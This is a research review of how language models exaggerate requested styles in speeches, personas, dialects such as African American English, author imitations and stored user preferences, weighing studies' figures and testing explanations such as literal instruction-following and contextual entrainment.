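The evidence is thin. The speech figures come from 17 model passages and 19 human ones, each a few hundred words long. The difference has a p-value of 0.03, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time. But Boggia tested seven genres. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value that low about one time in five. Boggia acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

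The age of the human speeches probably matters less than it seems to. Boggia suggests that older speeches may use such figures more often, in which case the models' excess would be larger in a comparison with modern speakers.

The counting method is a bigger problem. In a check on Italian texts, 82 percent of the passages it flagged in model writing were real self-corrections, compared with only 17 percent in human writing. The rest were ordinary contrasts. Nobody has tested the English version separately, but if it makes similar mistakes, it has overstated the human rate and understated the gap between models and humans. It may also have missed human corrections that use other wording.

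### Larger comparisons of default style

Other studies cover many more models and genres, but mostly measure how models write by default. They are still useful here because a model has to override that default to write in a requested style.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, from September 2025, has 16 models continue passages of human prose. It uses a method that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. Software counts 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and second-person pronouns, and combines those that tend to occur together into six scales. One scale runs from "involved" writing, which is informal and interactive, to writing packed with information. Another measures how narrative a text is.

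Any consistent shift away from the human style reflects the model's own habits. Most models made the English texts denser with information and less involved, but had much less trouble with narrative. In PSST, by contrast, the models' speeches were more interactive and oral than human ones. The two results are compatible if models write densely by default and overcorrect when a prompt asks for something livelier. This would also fit Claude's use of self-correction, which was too rare in informal answers and too frequent in speeches. The explanation is a conjecture, since no single study has tested the same recent models on both tasks.

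One passage in the benchmark does look like over-stylization. In a memoir about the word "hope", the human writer's continuation calls it "a 'try' word", while GPT-4.5's describes "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving". The researchers chose this example to show a less successful model, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4.5 writes this way.

The overall ranking had little to do with a model's maker or release date. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts, with a shift about as large as the difference between the two halves of those texts. Models from the same company usually didn't resemble each other in style. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made no systematic difference.

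The system prompt did affect style. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 once with a short instruction and once with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one. Anyone who compares one model in its chat app with another through an API with no added system prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of the system prompts.

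The size of the shift also depends on the language. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall shift of nearly 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. Part of the gap arises because the Czech score combines eight scales and the English score six. Even so, a model that is good at English styles may be a poor choice for writing a speech in a smaller language.

A single average can also hide complete failures. The chat version of Llama 3.1 failed badly on some English texts, where its outputs all scored nearly the same whatever the original was like. The project's website, the Czech National Corpus' *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, plots each text as a dot, so readers can see whether a model is slightly off on every text or fails badly on a few.

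*Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison by number of texts. It applies Biber's features to 467,985 texts in eight genres, from recipes and poetry to news. The texts, written by people and 11 models including GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, come from a collection published in 2024, so the comparison doesn't cover more recent models. A typical prompt gives only the genre and a title, as in "Write the abstract for the academic paper titled", and doesn't specify a style.

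For each genre, Rallapalli and colleagues averaged the features of the human texts and of each model's texts, then mapped all 96 averages by similarity. Averages for the same genre tended to be close together, whether a human or a model wrote the texts, so a model's news report is typically more like a human news report than like the same model's recipe. Models evidently adapt their style to the genre without being told to, so some of the style in a requested speech would appear even if the prompt named only the occasion.

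The models still differed from human writing within each genre. They overused both contractions, which are informal, and nouns made from verbs and adjectives, which make prose dense and formal. Placing a model on a single scale from informal to formal could therefore be misleading. The models also underused "though" and "although", and sentence openers such as "well" and "anyway". Chat models tended to resemble one another.

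Rallapalli and colleagues describe these differences as robust to prompting. Their prompts contained no style instructions, so their data can't show whether the differences would persist under such instructions. They make the claim because their results resemble those of an earlier experiment in which models continued human prose, but the two studies used largely different models.

The most useful feature for telling human and model texts apart was variety of vocabulary. The models' average was close to the human average, but human texts clustered more tightly around it. A model can therefore have an excess near zero and still write unlike people, if some of its texts fall far above the human range and others below it.

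### Choosing a model by its size

In newer work, Nieth and colleagues tested seven open chat models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families. Their prompts describe a situation, such as who is talking and about what, and leave the model to work out the appropriate language. All the models differed from people in all five registers. The model closest to people varied by register, and size again didn't determine which it was.

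*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared 13 models on 24 features of default style, including headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". The correlation between model size and distance from human text was 0.21 (p = 0.49), which is no evidence of a relationship, but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The sizes of the three commercial models are also unpublished. The human texts were a general sample of training data, so a model that answered with headings and lists was compared partly with novels and forum posts.

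Boggia's results for speeches suggest the opposite, since the two larger Claude models overused self-correction and the smallest didn't. If that holds up in a bigger test, a company that upgrades to a larger model for better speeches could get more of this mannerism. But three models from one developer are too few to establish a rule, as were the three sizes of Llama 2.

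## Checking personas, dialects and named authors

Some style instructions name a kind of person, a dialect or an author rather than an occasion for a speech. The instructions for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, for example, called for a nerdy mentor. Models exaggerate in response to these instructions too, but less consistently than in PSST's speeches. The same text often has too much of one feature and too little of another. This may be because models overdo traits that people can easily name, such as a slogan or the word "ain't", and miss those that are harder to describe.

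### Personas

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) gives a way to measure caricature. It defines a caricature as a portrayal that sets its subject apart from everyone else, which it calls *individuation*, and exaggerates the features that do so. A portrait that gives a huge nose to a man with an ordinary one is inaccurate but not a caricature, because his nose doesn't set him apart.

Their test compares three sets of texts, each with 100 outputs from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. To test how GPT-4 portrays a nonbinary person discussing computers, the sets are:

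- forum comments on computers by a nonbinary person, which are the texts under test;
- forum comments on computers by "a person";
- forum comments by a nonbinary person on no stated topic.

To measure individuation, a program converts each comment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A classifier is trained on 80 percent of the comments about computers, then predicts which of the remaining 20 percent came from the nonbinary persona. Its accuracy is the individuation score. If the score is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, the test stops, because a text that looks just like the default can't be a caricature.

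The exaggeration test finds the words that are significantly more common in the comments without a topic than in those by "a person", and the reverse. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives a direction that runs from the topic towards the persona. The score is then

exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here s is the average cosine similarity between the tested comments and that direction, t is the same average for the comments by "a person", and p is the average for the comments without a topic. Cosine similarity ranges from −1, when two embeddings point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. With invented values of −0.1 for t, 0.3 for p and 0.2 for s, the score is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A score near 0 means that the comments read like anyone's remarks about computers, while a score near 1 means that they read as if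 the prompt had never mentioned computers.

When GPT-4 simulated nonbinary commenters, they tended to talk about identity when the topic was computers. Across 15 personas and a range of topics, the classifier distinguished every persona from the default more often than chance. In simulated interviews its accuracy was above 0.95 for all of them, so only the exaggeration score differed meaningfully between personas. On the forum, that score was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and generally low for men and women. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and the score fell steadily as the researchers narrowed the health topic. If the prompt gives only "health" as the topic, the model has little to write about except the persona, so a user can reduce the problem by asking a more specific question.

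However, the comparison texts all come from GPT-4, so a high score shows that naming the persona pulled the text away from the topic, but not that real people would have stayed closer to it. Someone who introduces themselves on a forum as nonbinary may well go on to discuss being nonbinary. The test also misses stereotypes that don't crowd out the topic. For example, simulated women had low scores, even though one of them, given no topic, wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner.

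In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) compared personas with the people they represented. They chose 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election, then had six models reply to posts those users had answered. One prompt gave the model only a number for the user's politics, from −1 for left to 1 for right. The other instead gave the user's names, profile text and 30 of their tweets.

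In one exchange, a post warned that non-voters were putting democracy at risk. The real user replied by telling the poster to think before voting for Biden. Gemma 3, a small Google model given the user's tweets, replied "Exactly!" and then attacked "the radical left" and "Sleepy Joe". Its partisan phrases are stronger than the user's own, and it seems to have agreed with an opponent by mistake.

Adding the tweets to the prompt made the simulated users more partisan. An automatic classifier found no clear support for either party in 48 percent of the real replies. For DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, the figure was 54 percent when the prompt gave only the political leaning, and 8 percent when it gave the tweets. The tweets also made Google's two models more abusive. About 5 percent of the real replies counted as toxic, and both models rose from below that rate to above it.

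Nudo and colleagues also say that the tweets increased the use of emojis and hashtags. Their data support this for emojis but mostly not for hashtags. Combining their figures for all the political groups gives the percentage of replies with at least one of each:

| Writer | Emoji: leaning only | Emoji: with tweets | Hashtag: leaning only | Hashtag: with tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 26 | 27 | 8 |
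| Gemma 3 | 9 | 61 | 38 | 27 |
| Mistral, large | 14 | 48 | 24 | 44 |
| Mistral, small | 81 | 77 | 79 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 | 64 | 65 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V2, small | 35 | 53 | 62 | 61 |

Roughly 10 percent of the real replies had an emoji and 3 percent had a hashtag. Every model overused hashtags with either prompt. Adding the tweets to the prompt increased hashtag use in only one model, and it brought Gemini 2.0 Flash much closer to the human rate. Three models used emojis at near the human rate without the tweets, but far above it with them. DeepSeek V3 put the rainbow emoji in its Democratic replies nearly 20 times as often as people did.

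Part of the distortion may come from the tweets. They come from a collection about the election, so the model's input makes each user appear to talk only about politics. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller tweet history might have changed the results.

They also report that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but the evidence for this is weak. They describe the difference in political hashtags as slight, and overall hashtag use suggests the opposite. With the tweets in the prompt, all six models put hashtags in a larger share of their Democratic replies than of their Republican ones (71 against 60 percent for DeepSeek V3), while among real users, Republican replies had hashtags at least as often as Democratic ones. Nudo and colleagues suggest that safety training may have a political slant, but they didn't test this.

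Models can over-stylize fictional characters too. In Maisto (2025), *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM*, four copies of Llama 3 8B played eight sessions of Dungeons & Dragons, one as the game master and three as characters from the web series *Critical Role*. The description of Grog, a barbarian, includes his low intelligence, impulsiveness and inability to read. The model's Grog says "Grog love treasure! Grog ready to go!" and cracks his knuckles. In a transcript from the series, the human players mostly say what their characters do, in ordinary sentences, and joke about each other's remarks.

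This is a small example and doesn't measure excess. The printed human dialogue doesn't include Grog's player, and the model is small and old. But in the same speech, Grog picks up a map and asks what "Beware the Guardian of the Gate" means. Unless the game master had already read those words aloud, the model exaggerated Grog's broken grammar yet had him read, even though he is illiterate.

### African American English

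African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar. Many Black Americans speak it, though not all do, and not all the time. Its speakers are well placed to judge an imitation. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) recruited 228 Black Americans to read the openings of real interviews and tweets, each followed by either the original continuation or a model's, without knowing which. The prompts asked the models for African American English and included two to five real examples.

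Readers rated how strongly they agreed that a continuation contained features of African American English, on a scale from −2 to +2. For the interviews, the average rating was 0.18 for the human originals, 1.18 for GPT-4o mini, 0.86 for Llama 3 and 0.72 for Mixtral. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 were rated significantly higher than the human speakers, while Mixtral's difference could be due to chance. Sandoval and colleagues say that some speakers might consider this excessive.

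The ratings don't show how large the excess is, because readers judged whether features were present, not how many there were. A passage with one unmistakable feature could score as high as one full of them. The human tweets are also a poor reference, because readers tended to disagree that they contained any features of African American English (average −0.57), even though they came from a collection of it. All three models scored well above the tweets.

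Readers mostly didn't find the models' writing mocking or offensive. For the interviews, the models' ratings on both questions were below zero and not significantly different from those of the human speakers. The exception was Llama's tweets, which readers slightly agreed sounded like mockery (0.14, against −0.79 for the human tweets), though they were neutral on whether they would be offended. Some individual texts were rated worse than average. One Mixtral continuation, which spells "to" as "tuh" and "my" as "mah" throughout, got the highest possible rating for mockery from one reader. So a text can exaggerate a dialect without offending its speakers, although respelling nearly every word is likely to offend them.

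Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted grammatical features instead of asking readers. Their human reference consists of 272 interviews with native speakers and a large sample of tweets. Three models wrote 1,000 interviews each and many thousands of tweets. Four of the seven features were:

- "ain't", as in "I ain't doing all that";
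- negative concord, or several negatives with one meaning, as in "I don't never have no problems";
- habitual "be", for something that happens regularly, as in "He be doing too much";
- "done" for a completed action, as in "I done lost my wallet".

These are the rates per 10,000 sentences:

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: "ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
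| Interviews: negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Interviews: habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Interviews: "done" | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tweets: "ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Tweets: negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Tweets: habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Tweets: "done" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Both models overuse some features of the dialect and underuse others. In the interviews, Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as people did, but negative concord only about a third as often. In its tweets, Llama used "ain't" nearly four times as often as people did, but almost never used habitual "be".

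The prompt for tweets named the dialect, but the interview prompt did not. It told the model to play an African American man or woman from a given city and to tell their life story in a natural, conversational way. Assuming that any Black interviewee must use "ain't" would itself be a stereotype. GPT-4o mini's almost standard English in the interviews may therefore be its default style rather than a failed attempt at the dialect.

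The counts for "ain't" are the most reliable, because a program only has to find one word. Dunlap and McCoy report at least 96 percent accuracy for every feature, but most of these features are rare. People used negative concord in about 5 percent of interview sentences, so a program that never detected it would still be right 95 percent of the time. The reported accuracy for negative concord is 97 percent, so there could still be many missed or false cases.

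The content of the interviews seems more exaggerated than the grammar. In the ten interviews per model that Dunlap and McCoy read closely, the narrators often described poverty, gangs and absent fathers, with basketball or the army as a way out. The tone was still upbeat, and the share of positive sentences was almost 20 percentage points higher in GPT-4o mini's interviews than in the real ones. The researchers didn't count the same themes in the real interviews, some of which must also describe hardship, so we don't know how much the models overuse these themes.

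Sandoval and colleagues' readers rated GPT-4o mini's writing the heaviest in dialect, but it was among the lightest by Dunlap and McCoy's counts. The prompts explain some of this difference, since one study's interview prompt asked for the dialect and gave examples, while the other's did neither. Readers also notice things that the seven counts leave out, such as spelling, slang and phrases like "you feel me". A text can therefore seem heavy in dialect to readers while using less of the dialect's grammar than real speech does.

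### Poets, presidents and strangers

Models learn the styles of famous authors in training. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write poems "exclusively in the style of" Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Each model wrote 300 poems per poet and 3,000 tweets per politician, and Alsadhan compared them with the same numbers of originals.

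Most of the measures come from LIWC, a program that scores texts from 0 to 100 by the kinds of words they contain. "Authentic" writing in LIWC is personal and self-revealing, "clout" is a confident, high-status voice, and a high "tone" score means positive emotion. Alsadhan also measured *perplexity*, which is how hard a text is for another language model (GPT-2) to predict. These are the medians for some of the measures:

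| Author and measure | Original | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman, authenticity | 60 | 88 | 84 | 93 |
| Wordsworth, authenticity | 26 | 81 | 78 | 91 |
| Trump, clout | 63 | 84 | 61 | 51 |
| Obama, clout | 80 | 95 | 92 | 64 |
| Trump, tone | 20 | 76 | 3 | 34 |
| Obama, tone | 20 | 97 | 89 | 78 |
| Trump, perplexity | 65 | 38 | 52 | 32 |
| Obama, perplexity | 64 | 28 | 25 | 18 |

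All three models' imitations of both poets were far more personal than the originals, and their imitations of Obama were far more positive. Gemini's imitation of Trump was much more negative than his real tweets and GPT-4o's was much more positive, while Claude's had less clout. The imitated poems were all more analytical than the originals, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's tweets were much less analytical than those of both politicians. This contradicts Alsadhan's conclusion that the imitations were universally more analytical.

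Trump's and Obama's real tweets have the same median tone score, 20.23, which is probably the score LIWC gives a short text with no emotional words. If so, many of the real tweets are neutral. The middle half of the scores for Trump's real tweets spans 79 points, while the middle half for Gemini's imitations of him spans 19. A real politician sometimes announces a meeting or thanks a host, but Gemini's imitations are angry almost every time. This is a form of exaggeration even if none of them is angrier than Trump's angriest real tweets.

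The imitations of the politicians also had too little variety. The 3,000 real Trump tweets contain about 5,100 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations contain about 630 in roughly the same amount of text. Some of this gap arises because the models wrote only about economics and healthcare, while the real tweets seem to cover whatever the politicians had posted. This difference in subject could also affect tone.

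The models did better on readability, which depends on the length of words and sentences. Gemini matched Wordsworth on all three readability measures, and GPT-4o matched Whitman. On perplexity, Claude's imitations of both poets did not differ significantly from the originals. But a classifier using just eight measures could tell imitations from originals 84 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the author and model.

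A private individual's style is a harder test, because the model has only the samples in the prompt to go on. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave each of six models three Amazon reviews by the same anonymous customer and asked for a new one about a different type of product. They repeated this for 100 customers whose reviews were especially consistent. The models date from around the end of 2025 and included Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

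The models' imitations mostly failed. Gupta and Ishihara measured the distance between reviews with a program that places texts by the same author close together. Two real reviews by one person were on average 0.20 apart and two by different people 0.37, so they counted an imitation as successful if it came within 0.265 of the samples. Gemini succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, Claude 2.5 percent, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5 percent, and the other three models never did. Most of the models' reviews were at least about as far from the samples as another person's would be.

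Gemini succeeded largely by copying the samples. About 700 sentences in its reviews exactly matched the samples under each of two prompts, including one that told it not to copy. The researchers also measured phrase reuse by the overlap in three-word sequences, where 1 means an identical sentence. The average closest match was 0.33 between two groups of reviews by the same person, about 0.9 for Gemini, and 0.09 to 0.29 for the other models.

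Except for Gemini, the models repeated a customer's favourite phrases less than the customer did. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the human figure comes from comparing three reviews with three others. Each model figure comes from comparing one review with three, which gives fewer chances of finding a close match.

### Are the overdone traits the easily named ones?

Much of this evidence fits the idea that models overdo the traits people can easily name. Someone asked to describe political arguments online would probably mention hashtags, which every model overused. Grog's broken grammar and Obama's optimism are equally obvious. The traits the models lacked were often harder to name, such as the range of Trump's vocabulary. In Maisto's game sessions, the models' dialogue had fewer emphatic particles (small words that stress a point) than even the fantasy novels in the comparison,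 although speech normally has about twice as many as books.

Several results don't fit:

- "Ain't" may be the best-known feature of African American English, yet GPT-4o mini used it half as often as people did in tweets, where the prompt named the dialect.
- Habitual "be" is also well known, and the models used too little of it in five of the six comparisons.
- A customer's pet phrases are easy to spot in three reviews, but most of the models didn't overuse them.
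- Few readers could say how long Wordsworth's words and sentences are, and Gemini got them about right.

Gupta and Ishihara's data also allow an indirect test of whether models rely on obvious traits. If they do, they should find it easier to imitate a customer whose style stands out from everyone else's. However, the correlation between distinctiveness and the distance of the imitation from the samples was between −0.16 and 0.15 for every model, and never significant. Consistency mattered more. Five of the six models came significantly closer to customers whose own reviews resembled one another. The test is limited because a style can be distinctive to a computer program without having any trait that a person could name.

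Models may instead overdo whatever is easy to insert, whether or not people can name it, and this explanation fits the dialect counts better. "Ain't", a hashtag and an emoji are each a single item that a writer can drop into almost any sentence. Negative concord requires changes to several words at once, and habitual "be" is correct only for regular actions. This would explain why Gemma's interviews have too much "ain't" and too little negative concord. It doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's tweets, which have too little "ain't" and twice as much habitual "be" as people's tweets.

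The idea that models exaggerate easily named traits is also too flexible as it stands. Gemini's angry imitation of Trump and GPT-4o's cheerful one both exaggerate something people associate with him, so either result would seem to confirm the idea. Even the excess authenticity in imitations of Wordsworth, which looks like a counterexample, can be made to fit because his best-known poem begins "I wandered lonely".

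A fair test would require researchers to decide in advance which traits are easy to name. They could ask a few dozen people to describe a style before any model writes in it, and record how many mention each trait. They could separately mark the traits that fit into a single word or symbol. If ease of naming matters more, models should most overuse the traits that most people mention, even those that take a whole sentence to express, such as Trump's boasting. If ease of insertion matters more, models should overuse single-word habits that hardly anyone mentions.

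## Testing whether literal instruction-following is the cause

Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's large excess may occur because the model is unable to understand how style works in public speaking, so it "executes instructions mechanically". On this view, when asked for an engaging speech, the model adds questions, appeals and comparisons without accounting for how many an audience will tolerate. Sun and colleagues introduce this explanation with "We assume" and don't test it.

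If literal instruction-following is the cause, models that follow instructions better should overdo a style more. Sun and colleagues hint at this when they call GPT-3.5 "known for its strong instruction-following ability", though they give no score. The prediction could fail even if this explanation is right, because a model that follows instructions more closely might also have a better idea of how people speak, which would make it overdo the style less.

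### Instruction-following scores for the PSST models

Two published tests together cover five of the six models. *FollowEval* (2023) includes GPT-3.5 and the two smaller Llama 2 models. *IHEval* (2025) mainly examines how models handle instructions of different priority, but its reference condition serves as a baseline. The figures below for that condition are averages over the seven tests that GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models took. The excess is the average over PSST's four dimensions, measured against TED talks.

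| Model | Excess over TED | *FollowEval* (%) | *IHEval* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7.5 | – | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.6 | – | 84.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6 | 16.8 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.4 | 26.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.9 | 65.0 | 81.8 |

The 2023 scores fit the prediction, since the three models rank in the same order for instruction-following and for excess. The 2025 scores show the opposite: Llama 3 70B followed instructions best and had the smallest excess, while GPT-3.5 followed them worst and had the largest. With only three models, a perfect match and a perfect reversal would each occur by chance one time in six, so neither result is strong evidence.

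GPT-3.5 scored much higher on instruction-following than the smaller Llama 2 models but lower than both Llama 3 models, yet its excess is more than twice that of any of them. Its instruction-following therefore can't be the whole reason its excess is so large.

Tests of this kind also don't measure a model's feel for style. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another one, IFEval, as about 500 instructions that simple rules can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". It therefore leaves out qualities that such rules can't check, such as whether a speech is compelling.

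Literal instruction-following explains why a model adds stylistic devices, but not why it keeps adding them. In the word-count example, a model that takes the instruction literally can stop at 401 words. Likewise, it could make a text "more suitable for delivering a speech" by adding one question and shortening some sentences. To keep going, the model would have to be maximizing style, perhaps because training rewarded it for style. A model that follows instructions literally should also obey a request for restraint, yet GPT-3.5 stayed more than 20 points above TED on every dimension when the prompt warned against overdoing it.

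### Jokes and emojis in formal letters

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest later evidence by testing how chat models use stored preferences. Many assistants keep notes on what a user likes and add them to the prompt in later conversations. If a user who enjoys jokes in everyday chat asks the assistant to write to a court clerk, the model has to leave the jokes out.

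The test has ten invented users, each with about 152 stored details. Five of these are preferences: a role, a format, a tone, a marker such as emojis or bold text, and a nickname. The models write letters to 39 recipients, each about a set matter, such as a loan for a bank or a lease for a landlord. Three of the researchers independently decided which preferences suited which letters, and kept only the cases on which they all agreed. For example, they accepted bold text in a letter to a tax agent, but not a humorous tone. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited a letter.

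Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then judged whether each preference showed in the finished letter. It agreed with a human reader on 89 percent of 300 checks. Two rates summarize the results:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences that the model applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate-application rate = suitable preferences that the model applied / all suitable preferences

A perfect model would score 0 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second. The leading commercial models in the test are from late 2025.

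| Model | Misapplication (%) | Appropriate application (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.2 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 87.6 |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60.3 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 87.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 49.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro applied about 2.9 of the 3.3 unsuitable preferences in a typical letter, and GPT-5.2 applied about 1.4. In the printed examples, a loan application opens with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" and a letter to an insurance agent comes from "Rambo". All ten models could list every preference correctly when asked, so they weren't confusing one user's preferences with another's.

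Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which apply preferences more readily also misapply them more. This would support the mechanical explanation, but it depends heavily on Mistral 7B, a small model that often ignored preferences of both kinds. The correlation between the two rates is 0.49 across all ten models, but 0.07 without Mistral 7B. Five of the models applied suitable preferences 87 to 89 percent of the time, yet their misapplication rates range from 41 to 86.5 percent, so a model can evidently follow a user's preferences where they are suitable without applying them everywhere.

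Comparisons within models give the mechanical explanation better support. Yoon and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. They switched reasoning on and off in K-EXAONE and compared the separate Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 235B. In both cases, reasoning raised the misapplication rate, the appropriate-application rate, and scores on IFBench, a test of instruction-following. Comparing versions of one model removes many of the other differences between models, but two models are a small sample, and the two Qwen versions may differ in more than reasoning.

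The model's written reasoning sometimes looks like mechanical execution. In one case, the model lists a school-newsletter format, a sarcastic tone, a teacher's perspective and the nickname "Joker" as "key requirements" and ticks off each one. In another, it identifies the letter as one for an immigration interview, labels the newsletter format "highly inappropriate" and drops it. So reasoning doesn't always make the problem worse. When the prompt explicitly told Qwen to leave out unsuitable preferences, the version with reasoning did better than the one without, which suggests that reasoning helps a model carry out its interpretation of the prompt.

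These results concern style used where it doesn't belong, while PSST measures how much a model overdoes a style that is appropriate. The judge decided only whether a letter followed a preference, so one emoji counted the same as thirty. A model could get a perfect score and still write nine jokes in a playful message where a person would write two. The results are relevant to over-stylization only if misplacing a style and overdoing it both come from treating a description of style as a list of things to include.

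Every model that Yoon and colleagues compared by type of preference often misapplied emojis and nicknames, while GPT-5.2 was much better at leaving out unsuitable roles and formats. This connects with the evidence on dialects and personas, because a model can insert an emoji or a nickname almost anywhere in a letter, as it can with "ain't" in an interview.

### The pull of words in the prompt

A model might also overdo a style for reasons other than following instructions. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (January 2026), Feng, Gan and colleagues attributed the misuse of stored preferences to *attraction bias*, a tendency to reuse and extend words or stylistic patterns already in the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, and attraction bias means that the prompt makes some tokens more likely whether or not they suit the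 request.

In their example, a user wants a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. The stored preference, for a lively home full of people with frequent small reunions, has nothing to do with the cat. The researchers marked words from the preference that didn't belong in the reply, including "reunion", "lively" and "atmosphere", and compared their probabilities with and without the preference in the prompt. The probabilities were close to zero without the preference but rose sharply when it was included, and the reply shifted towards a party.

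A small increase in a word's probability at each token can change a whole reply. To use invented numbers, suppose that "lively" has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next token at every point in a 200-token reply. It will then appear in about one reply in fifty. If the stored preference makes it 50 times more likely at each point, it will appear once per reply on average. The first "lively" may then make a second one more likely, because the model's own words become part of the text it is continuing.

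The cat example is weak evidence on its own because it is a single conversation and the researchers picked the words by hand. It also can't distinguish an attraction to words like "lively" from literal instruction-following, since a model that treats stored preferences as instructions would favour "lively" too.

Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results are mixed. When models were asked how a preference bore on a request, Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the four, recognized irrelevant preferences only 6 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5, 28 percent for GPT-4.1, 38 percent for DeepSeek V3 and 86 percent for people. When the models wrote full replies, Qwen did best, handling irrelevant preferences correctly in 38 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 8 percent for the others. But it also followed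 fewer of the preferences that should have determined the reply, so its advantage may come from using preferences less in general, as with Mistral 7B.

Feng and colleagues took the idea of attraction bias from *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which calls it contextual entrainment and provides much stronger evidence. The researchers in that study placed a short text before an unfinished factual statement and measured how the probabilities of possible answers changed. After "Japan is in Asia", for example, the models gave "Asia" a higher probability as the continent where Greece is located. Putting a single random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question also made that word a more likely answer. These words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five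 models, including an instruction-tuned one. Instruction-following can't explain it, because a random word isn't an instruction.

However, this experiment concerns words already in the prompt. Copying could explain a speech that repeats "captivating", but not GPT-3.5's use of "my friends", which isn't in any of PSST's short prompts. Attraction can explain over-stylization only if a word in the prompt also makes related words and phrases more likely.

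Several studies suggest that details in a prompt can influence the output even when the model isn't told to use them. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found that irrelevant details in a prompt affected the content of the output in 13 models. For example, a model told that a person likes yellow might make them a school bus driver. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) examines the same effect when the prompt contains a secret and tells the model to hide it. The secret can still influence the themes of unrelated creative writing. A model that only followed instructions would keep the secret out, so this is another sign that the effect is distinct from instruction-following.

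Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured copying from the prompt separately from the wider pull towards similar text. They put an opinion in the prompt, asked a question on another subject, and calculated how much more likely various sentences became as answers. In the Qwen3 family, each token of a sentence repeated from the prompt became about 50 times more likely on average in the smallest model and about 29 times in the largest. Sentences that were neither in the prompt nor relevant to the question also became more likely, by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.8 per token in the smallest models of the four families and 2.2 to 2.7 in the largest. Copying therefore weakened as models grew, while the pull towards similar text strengthened.

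Liu and Chu suggest that larger models are better at picking up "topical or stylistic features" from the prompt. They didn't measure style, but the sentences were all statements of opinion, so their form may have caused some of the effect.

Liu and Chu found that this pull grows with model size, including in the Llama 2 family. If it caused over-stylization, larger models should overdo styles more, but of the three Llama 2 models in PSST, the 70B version had the smallest excess. The effect of size also depends on the kind of copying. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) finds that larger models are less affected by misleading statements related to the question, but more affected by random words.

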